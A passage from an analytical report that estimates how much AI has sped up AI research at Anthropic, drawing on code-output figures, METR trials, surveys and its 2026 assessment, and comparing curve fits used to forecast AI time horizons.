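But people may not choose sensibly. They may write code because coding with AI is fun or because their employer encourages it. The METR trial gives some reason to doubt people's judgement, since the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa expects this problem to grow as the tools improve, whereas wordiness should distort the count by a more constant factor.

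The figure also averages total code over everyone who contributed any in the previous twelve months, so a few very prolific engineers could account for much of the rise. Some of the code is valuable but has little to do with research, so it doesn't make the next AI system arrive sooner. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's service for software developers. Anthropic quotes the engineer in charge as estimating that the work would have taken a person four years.

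Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The uplift could be higher, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, a calculated uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree, including Nate Rush, who accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to inferring so much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has risen closer to 2.5-fold. In that case, the first row of the table of code increases applies, and the uplift is between 1.45 and 1.72. The trial is compatible with Rush's figure for wordiness, but nobody has measured the share of low-value code, so we can't tell from the public evidence whether uplift is above or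 below 2. The 3% band covers only the uncertainty about σ, the smallest of the uncertainties here.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Researchers who work 2.83 times as fast don't make the company's AI progress 2.83 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa takes a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in compute^0.45

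If we count only AI's contribution and hold compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 gives a research speed-up of 1.77. This helps reconcile the estimate with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a doubling. In the latest full quarter at that time, code output had risen 5.8-fold, which gives an uplift of 2.41 and a speed-up of 1.62. A doubling would need an uplift of about 3.5, which means roughly 12 times the old code output if researchers spent half their time on code.

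The exponent also shrinks disagreements about uplift. For time shares of 30% and 70%, the range narrows from 1.87–4.29 to 1.41–2.23. However, the formula is another Cobb-Douglas function, here of labour and compute, and the code figures don't show whether an elasticity of 1 is right for that pair.

### Emergent constraints in climate science

Climate scientists have used observations to narrow a family of models for about two decades, long enough to learn how often this fails. They have dozens of climate models that all reproduce the present climate reasonably well but disagree about the future. An *emergent constraint* is a relation, found by comparing many such models, between something measurable today and something the models predict. Hall, Cox and colleagues, in *Progressing Emergent Constraints on Future Climate Change*, write it as *Y* = *f*(*X*) + ε, where *X* is the measurable quantity,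 *Y* is the prediction and ε is a small error. Scientists measure the real *X* and keep only the values of *Y* consistent with that measurement.

The earliest documented example concerns snow. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. Climate models differ by a factor of about three in how strong they project this effect to be as the planet warms. But the same effect occurs every spring, and the stronger it is in a model's spring, the stronger it is in that model's long-term projection, in a nearly one-to-one relation. Satellites and weather stations can measure the spring effect, so scientists can tell which models overestimate it. The relation was just as strong in the next generation of models.

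Most attempts have tried to estimate something harder, *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 proposed constraints and found only four credible. Another six had no clear, testable physical explanation. Five of the 19 were old enough to check against models not used to develop them, and the strong correlation disappeared in four of those five. With so many measurable quantities and so few models, some strong correlations will appear by chance.

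Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 constraints on a newer generation of models. Eight had been statistically significant in the previous generation, but only five were in the new one. The constraints' ranges for climate sensitivity also became 51% wider on average. Chance may explain some of the decline. But the new models also represent clouds differently, and a relation that depends on one process weakens when other processes start to matter.

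Hall and colleagues propose three tests for deciding which constraints to trust: a plausible mechanism connects *X* to *Y*, researchers have confirmed that this mechanism produces the relation in the models, and the relation holds in models that weren't used to find it. A known mechanism isn't enough. Schlund and colleagues retested three of the four constraints that Caldwell and colleagues had found credible. One became much stronger, one weakened but remained significant, and one nearly vanished, explaining 3% of the variation between models, down from 28%.

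Kwa's result passes the first of these tests more easily than most climate constraints do. It follows algebraically from the equations, so the reason for it is fully known and it can't be a chance correlation. But it has a weakness that Hall and colleagues describe for climate models, which is that an observation can't reveal an error shared by every model in the family. Every CES model in the first table assumes that all lines are equally valuable and that researchers divide their time well. The uncertainty is therefore larger than the spread within the family. In *How Are Emergent Constraints Quantifying Uncertainty and What Do They Leave Behind?*, Williamson and Sansom (2019) similarly find that the usual statistical assumptions in climate research are hard to defend and lead scientists to understate uncertainty.

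The model with uneven speed-ups is a small out-of-sample test of Kwa's result, because it is outside the family in which Kwa found it. The narrow range didn't hold in this model, but the uplift was still above 2. A stronger test would use records of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time. If σ is 0.5, the share of time spent on code should have fallen from 50% to about 34% in late 2025, when code output was 2.5 times the old level, and to 17% by the second quarter of 2026. If σ is 2, it should have risen to 66% and then 83%. Someone with the records could estimate σ from the first period and check whether it predicts the share in the second. The records would have to come from Anthropic, and the evidence might not be published even if outsiders were given access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of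 the evidence METR had found most informative.

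## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's code output suggests a researcher uplift of about 2.5, but that figure depends on how much of the extra code is useful. Researchers have also timed programmers at work, asked them how much AI helps, read records of their sessions with AI agents, counted discoveries, and tracked how fast new AI systems improve. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because of error and partly because the methods measure different things. For example, a programmer can finish one task faster without producing more valuable work in a week.

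### Timing programmers

Randomly assigning when people may use AI should even out differences in skill and task difficulty. METR ran a trial of this kind in early 2025, and Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces its abstract. Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

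In METR's trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. METR looked at 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards. The slowdown persisted across its analyses, so METR thought the trial's design was unlikely to be the main cause.

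That result is out of date because today's AI systems are far more capable. The programmers' misjudgement still matters, though, because many later estimates rely on people's beliefs about how much AI speeds them up. Tasks took the programmers 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, but they believed the tasks had taken 0.8 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, so dividing newer survey answers by 1.5 would not reliably correct them.

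METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February that the design no longer worked well. Programmers had come to expect so much from AI that the trial was missing many of the tasks they thought AI would help with most, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users too. Lower pay may have contributed, as METR offered $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI cuts the time for seven of them by 10% and for the other three by 60%, which saves 25% overall. If the programmer keeps those three out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the measured saving is only 10%. METR therefore considers its new estimate a likely lower bound. This selection seemed to affect a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias, but METR expects it to get worse as AI improves.

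Another reason the method became unreliable, according to METR (2026), is that some people run several agents at once. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take 90 minutes by hand, sets an agent to work on each, and finishes all three after two hours. The programmer has done four and a half hours' work in two, but a trial that times each task separately would record a slowdown, because each took 33% longer than it would have by hand.

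*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a METR pilot from November 2026, avoids some of these problems. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (giving an AI system further training). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so they couldn't hold back the tasks best suited to AI or end up having to work without it. But this design measures only how much more one AI system helps than another. To estimate the total uplift, researchers would have to chain such comparisons back to a system whose uplift they already knew.

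### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys are cheap and don't require anyone to work without AI. For a study published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced as of March 2026. The median answer was threefold for speed and 1.4- to 2-fold across three questions about value. METR calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. The main flaw it cites is that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately, and it doubts that the gains were as large as respondents reported.

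AI can increase the speed of people's work and the value of that work by different amounts, even if people report both accurately, because they change what they work on. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value.

Suppose a programmer used to spend 40 hours a week fixing bugs. With AI, the same bugs take 20 hours, so uplift on old tasks is 2. The programmer spends the other 20 hours generating charts that would have taken 400 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 440 hours without AI, an uplift of 11 on new tasks. If the charts are worth as much as 50 hours of the old bug-fixing, the week's work is worth 90 hours of it, an uplift in value of 2.25.

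The gain in value should lie between the other two if people choose their work sensibly. Here it should be at least 2, because the programmer could have fixed twice as many bugs instead, and at most 11, because the programmer could always have made charts by hand and chose not to. Value is the measure closest to researcher uplift, but most people probably find it easier to imagine doing their current work by hand, which gives the highest of the three numbers.

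Anthropic's surveys of its own staff have given much larger figures. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and objected to the survey's sample size, question granularity and framing. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic later reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that one straightforward reading of this claim is a researcher uplift of 4, and that a gain of that size is very unlikely.

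An outside estimate from shortly before the announcement was much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later. This is also one person's judgement, but it covers only engineering, where AI presumably helps more than in the rest of research.

The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls in October. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Task substitution may also explain much of the number. The programmer in the example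 could honestly report an elevenfold gain while producing 2.25 times as much value.

### Transcripts and discoveries

Researchers can estimate the speedup from transcripts of people's sessions with AI agents, without relying on people's memory. In *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (February 2026), Amy Deng of METR examined 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. There are good reasons to treat estimates of productivity gains from such transcripts as upper bounds. The transcripts cover only work that people chose to give an agent, which is likely to be the work agents do best. They also include work, such as the charts above, that nobody would have done by hand.

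Transcripts also leave out the rest of the working week. If an agent makes half of someone's work ten times as fast and doesn't affect the other half, all the work together takes 55% as long as before, which is only a 1.8-fold speedup. Someone who looked only at the transcripts would estimate a tenfold speedup. Estimates from transcripts and from the follow-up trial therefore err in opposite directions, so using both methods on the same group of people could in principle bracket the true figure.

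In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked at results instead of working time, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. According to their findings, as quoted by Human Progress, the discovery of security vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. The discovery of mathematical results had accelerated somewhat, although this was harder to measure objectively. The discovery of optimisations (ways to make programs or algorithms more efficient) had not accelerated dramatically.

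Optimisations are the closest of the three to AI research, so this is some evidence against a large speed-up as of August. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep such discoveries secret, and Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that they do. Counts of discoveries also depend on how many people are looking, so a rise in reported vulnerabilities could partly reflect an increase in searchers rather than how much AI helps each one.

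### Measuring the pace inside Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, started from Anthropic's output. Between 12 August and 29 October, its investigators studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. The data included test scores for unreleased systems, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, according to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

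The main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's private index of benchmark results. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This result includes unreleased systems, three of which, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, had finished training runs between July and October. METR says its figure is higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, because it includes the newer systems. Mowshowitz argues that these systems also help to settle what kind of change took place, because they are too far above the old trend for Mythos to have been a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. The public systems alone would leave that possibility open.

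METR judges that Anthropic is improving its systems at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That range is wider than the index's confidence interval, which is reasonable because the interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that the investigators' expectations biased them towards finding a large speed-up.

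### Why compute can't explain the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Continued growth in compute still produces part of each year's progress, but the old trend already included that growth. Compute would have had to grow faster than before to make the index rise faster.

In the paper behind the Epoch index, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and growth in compute explained about 0.25 units of that. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units, so compute was growing by a factor of 10^(0.25 / 0.39), or 4.4, a year. A pace 1.9 times as fast would be 1.05 units a year. For compute alone to have supplied the extra 0.5 units, its contribution would have had to rise to 0.75 units a year, which would have required compute to grow by a factor of 10^(0.75 / 0.39), or roughly 80, a year.

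The conversion rate comes from Meta's Llama systems and may be quite inaccurate for Anthropic's. Even so, a change from about fourfold to near 80-fold growth would be hard to miss in Anthropic's records, which METR could see. Outsiders, who can only estimate Anthropic's compute from its spending, could not have ruled out this cause as firmly.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Test scores and dates are enough to calculate the slope, but working out how much of the change came from AI also requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it, which nobody can observe. Over the same period, staff numbers and computing power for experiments changed, training data improved, and new training methods were introduced, so ruling out training compute still leaves these other possible explanations.

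METR concludes that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, and Infobae gives its estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. The share translates into a research speed-up as follows. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore multiplies the pace by 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. In general,

research speed-up from AI = *r* / (1 + (1 − *s*) × (*r* − 1))

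Here *r* is the new pace divided by the old one, and *s* is AI's share of the increase. The table applies this to METR's central figure for the pace and to the values that it would not find surprising:

| New pace relative to the old | AI caused half of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 3.00 |

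Even if everyone agreed that the pace had doubled, AI could have sped up research by a factor of anywhere from 1.33 to 2, depending on the share of the increase attributed to AI. The formula is also based on an old pace with no AI help, but Anthropic's staff already used AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI is probably a little higher.

The timing also makes it harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. The code figures fit this. Code output at that time was 2.5 times its old level, which implies that research sped up by a factor of only about 1.3. But fitting a straight line to the scores since October 2025 assumes a constant pace. If the pace stayed constant while AI's contribution grew over the year, the other causes must have faded at a matching rate,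 which would be a coincidence. It seems at least as likely that the pace rose during the year but there are too few systems to detect it.

### Comparing the estimates

Greenblatt's rough formula, in which research speed-up is researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55 when compute is fixed, puts several of these estimates on the same footing:

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Implied research speed-up |
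|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, value of work, March 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code output, second quarter of 2026 | about 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

Kwa's estimate matches the 1.67 that follows from METR's central figures. This is encouraging because one estimate comes from lines of code and the other from test scores. But METR staff made both estimates, the estimates cover slightly different months, and the exponent of 0.55 is a guess.

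The fourfold gain fits badly with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall progress. Either the fourfold figure didn't measure researcher uplift or the formula overestimates the speed-up, and Redwood Research's doubts support the first explanation. The twelvefold gain implies a speed-up of 3.9, which is above the highest value in the previous table. If that gain were accurate, research at Anthropic would have to depend much more on computing power than the formula assumes. A simpler explanation is that employees were estimating how long their current tasks would have taken without AI.

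Mowshowitz quotes METR as finding the interviews and surveys "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace of progress. They are also consistent with many other speedups, so they add little to the evidence from the index.

### Objections to METR's assessment

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted parts of the full report, which ran to about 100 pages. METR kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and that its findings relied on that material. It acknowledges that the public must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Publishing everything might not have ended the argument, since researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the data.

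KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR does not take payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their systems and free use of them. This independence is a reason to take METR's conclusions seriously, but it doesn't replace an outside check. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

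METR warns that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Such tasks are also the easiest to train on, so AI help with research could raise scores on them first. METR's conclusion is explicitly about well-specified tasks, so the warning doesn't contradict it. But the warning matters for forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher, because that milestone also requires judgement about which research is worth doing, and progress in that judgement might not have accelerated at all.

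The old pace may also have been unusually slow. If a fair baseline were 20% faster than the one METR used, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The industry was not slow in those years, since the public index shows a speed-up in April 2024, near the start of METR's comparison period. The objection is therefore strongest if Anthropic in particular was lagging. Part of the acceleration would then come from a smaller company catching up as its resources grew, and that part would stop once it had caught up.

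The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. As with compute, these inputs could explain it only if they grew faster after October 2025 than before. A company that increases its research budget by the same percentage every year can keep up a steady pace of progress even as discoveries get harder to make, and the old trend already reflects that growth.

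METR's data rule this out for training compute, but spending also pays for staff, experiments and training data. If a larger budget had sped up research independently of AI, AI's share of the acceleration would be lower than 80%. If that share were one half, AI would be speeding up research by a third instead of two thirds. The objection therefore casts much more doubt on how much of the acceleration is due to AI than on the slope. Settling it would require yearly figures for each input, and METR saw several of these, including staff numbers. Its 80% estimate allows for other inputs, but the public can't check whether that allowance is large enough.

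The assessment could also err in the other direction. As AI takes over more research tasks, it could speed up progress further, and an average over the past year would then understate the current pace.

### Anthropic's response and its safety threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was accelerating Anthropic's work but found the size of the effect hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would damage Anthropic commercially and could help other companies accelerate, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

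Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, quotes the definition as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". In that report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. According to Benzinga (2026), the company believed at the time that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR later judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration.

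These descriptions involve two different comparisons. By METR's central figures, Anthropic is progressing roughly twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and about 1.67 times as fast as it would now without AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on the assessment and the policy's wording, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Someone who accepted the same data but counted only AI's contribution could reasonably disagree.

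On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future systems, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy applies in either case, so the company did not have to determine how much of the past year's acceleration came from AI. Its expectation depends on whether progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold back further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of these possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the finding.

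## Choosing between curves that fit the same past data

Forecasts of whether AI progress will keep accelerating depend partly on which curve the forecaster extends, and curves of very different shapes can fit the same past results. The table shows three invented histories of the best AI system's time horizon.

| | Two years ago | One year ago | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
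| Constant doubling time | 9 minutes | 75 minutes | 10 hours | 80 hours | 640 hours |
| Accelerating | 9 minutes | 61 minutes | 10 hours | 149 hours | 3,380 hours |
| S-curve | 9 minutes | 74 minutes | 8.9 hours | 40 hours | 71 hours |

The first curve doubles every four months throughout. The second speeds up, with 2.7 doublings in the first year, 3.3 in the second, 3.9 in the third and 4.5 in the fourth. The third starts out doubling every four months but levels off below a ceiling of 80 hours. Up to now, the curves never differ by more than a factor of 1.25, far less than the error in a typical measurement. Two years from now, the highest is almost 50 times the lowest.

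*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and all four fit about equally well. On METR's logarithmic scale, a straight line means a constant doubling time. The dates below are when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The post links the 125-year threshold to the Automated Coder.

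| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The straight line puts the first date 10 months later than the quadratic does, and the second 31 months later. The choice of curve also matters more than some large disagreements about measurement. A stricter definition of 80% success cut the horizons in this analysis roughly tenfold, although a statistician who works with METR found no such drop. The tenfold reduction delayed the 125-year date by only 10 months on the quadratic and 20 on the straight line.

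The post also fits a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The fitting method starts from a prior belief about that date and updates it using the data. The data barely changed that belief, so a date read off such a curve is roughly the one assumed at the start.

### Overfitting and the out-of-sample test

Adding a parameter to a curve never worsens its best fit to past data, and usually improves it. But some of the improvement may come from matching quirks in the data that won't recur. This is called *overfitting*, and it makes forecasts worse.

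Suppose 12 record-setting systems came out two months apart, with horizons that doubled every four months, except that the last system's horizon was twice what the trend predicts. Refitting a straight line to all 12 shortens the doubling time from 4 months to 3.7 and raises the forecast for two years ahead 1.7-fold. Refitting a quadratic raises the same forecast 28-fold. The quadratic fits the last system better, but if that system was a fluke, its forecast is far too high.

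In an *out-of-sample test*, a forecaster checks for overfitting by fitting a curve to some of the data and scoring its predictions of the rest. To test how well the curve forecasts, the forecaster has to hold back the most recent results, because removing one from the middle of the series tests how well the curve fills gaps.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI ran a test of this second kind on four measures. Two were its own capability index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The others were an index built from several maths benchmarks and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The candidates ran from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

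| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two separate lines | Reasoning systems have their own starting level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, at whatever date fits best |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The pace rises as a power of time |
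| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Capability becomes infinite at a finite date |

For time horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the results up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next result, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this until the series ended. The other measures have shorter records, so their tests began between June 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI scored each curve by the square root of its average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. It had chosen predictions up to six months ahead as the main test in advance, so it couldn't pick whichever forecast length gave the most striking result.

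A curve's narrow win might depend on a single system. Epoch AI therefore removed each data point in turn (or each tenth of the series, for daily data) and checked whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is a rough check of stability and doesn't give a formal confidence level.

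Separate straight lines for reasoning systems and other systems predicted best across the capability index, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning systems, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. But several other faster-than-linear curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The test is good evidence that progress since 2023 has not kept to one constant pace, but it doesn't distinguish a single step up to a faster, steady pace from an acceleration that is still going on. Forecasters would extend a straight line in the first case and a curve in the second.

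On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. This may be because systems get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Progress may also have accelerated without showing up in the data, since WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning systems. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and maths, where computers can mark the answers and developers can easily train systems to do better. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

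The winning curve, which has a separate line for reasoning systems, also benefits from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning system in the data, in September 2024, so someone forecasting time horizons in January 2024 could not have drawn that line. Epoch AI's procedure fits each curve without the later scores, but the people who chose the curves had already seen them. The curve's good fit is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

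### The S-curve hypothesis

Reasoning systems can also be grounds for expecting a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, treat reasoning as a new technology that gave progress a temporary boost. Their formula, in simplified notation, is

horizon = *a* × base ability × (1 + *c* × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from initial training and from later training that doesn't target reasoning. Reasoning ability is zero for systems without it, and *c* sets how strongly it multiplies base ability. Both abilities follow S-curves over time, growing exponentially at first and slowing after an *inflection point* halfway to their ceilings.

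Because the two abilities multiply, one can keep the total growing while the other levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for any number of technologies. If three technologies each double every year, for example, the total grows eightfold a year. It grows fourfold a year after one levels off, twofold after the second does, and stops growing after the third. On this view, a long exponential trend is a series of separate breakthroughs, and it continues only if new ones keep arriving.

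Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they expected reasoning to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. They also fitted a single S-curve directly to the horizons, and its inflection point was in June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

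The single S-curve fits those 15 systems much better than METR's exponential does, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but this is weak evidence for the S-curve. Ge and colleagues say they evaluated every curve in-sample, on the same data they fitted it to, because there were too few systems to hold any back. Their main formula also has more parameters than METR's. They chose the single S-curve to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR minimises errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Scoring both curves on the horizons favours the S-curve and gives most of the weight to the few longest horizons.

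METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown. Without a slowdown, the estimated ceiling depends on tiny differences in the data. Suppose the exponential trend predicts a horizon of 10 hours for the newest system. If the system's measured horizon is 9.5 hours, an S-curve through that point has a ceiling of 190 hours. A measurement of 9 hours lowers the ceiling to 90 hours, and a measurement of 8 hours lowers it to 40. METR can't measure horizons anywhere near that precisely.

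The subtitle of the paper's conference version, *Position*, is an unqualified claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. The abstract gives a more modest aim, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and the data from 2025 support that more modest claim.

### How the S-curves have fared

Systems measured since then rule out the single S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The forum user tdko lists METR's horizons for two systems released on either side of June 2025, 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the implied ceiling is between three and four hours. METR published an estimate of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper appeared, but that system is not among the 15. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview came later, and even the low ends of their intervals, 5 and 8.5 hours,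 are above the ceiling.

The two-part formula has also forecast badly. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 gives about 5 hours in April 2026 and 7 hours in July. METR's interval for Mythos Preview, released in April, lies entirely above 5 hours. Base and reasoning ability could each at most double after their inflection points, so the horizon could reach at most about 28 hours. METR puts GPT-6 Astra, from September, at about a working week. That comparison is less secure because METR used a new task set and estimated the times for the longest tasks, but the formula's forecasts were already too low before the plateau was due.

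OpenAI's internal measures show no plateau either. The success rate of its agents on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled between March and October. OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions may not be comparable enough to prove an acceleration, but neither shows a slowdown.

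The seven-month exponential also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast made in January for the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster pace was real, and gave a one-in-five chance of a horizon above about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 with three months of the year left.

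The fitted dates and ceilings have failed, but the underlying idea, that each source of progress eventually runs out, could still be right. Ge and colleagues could add a third S-curve for whatever drove progress in 2026, such as AI's growing help with research. But if they added a new curve after every surprise, their hypothesis would predict nothing. To make it testable, they would have to specify in advance which technologies are still improving and when each will level off.

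### Few systems, and a choice of which to count

Epoch AI's tests include many overlapping predictions but provide little independent evidence. The time between the first fit and publication was long enough for four separate six-month periods for time horizons, three each for the capability and maths indices, and two for WeirdML V2. The measures also share many AI systems, so one unusual release can affect several of them at once.

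A forecaster has to decide which releases to count. If only record-setting systems count, a company that releases small improvements more often can appear to be progressing faster. Epoch AI repeated its comparison using the leading companies' main releases, and again using the best score available on each day, and reached the same broad conclusions. These checks can't make up for missing measurements, though. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable systems, and in May it had no horizon measurements for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

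Whether a new system looks ahead of trend also depends on which systems it is compared with. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Outsiders converted the same scores to the public scale, which includes systems from OpenAI and Google, and found Mythos Preview roughly on trend. It could have been an unusually large advance for Anthropic and still have been typical for the industry.

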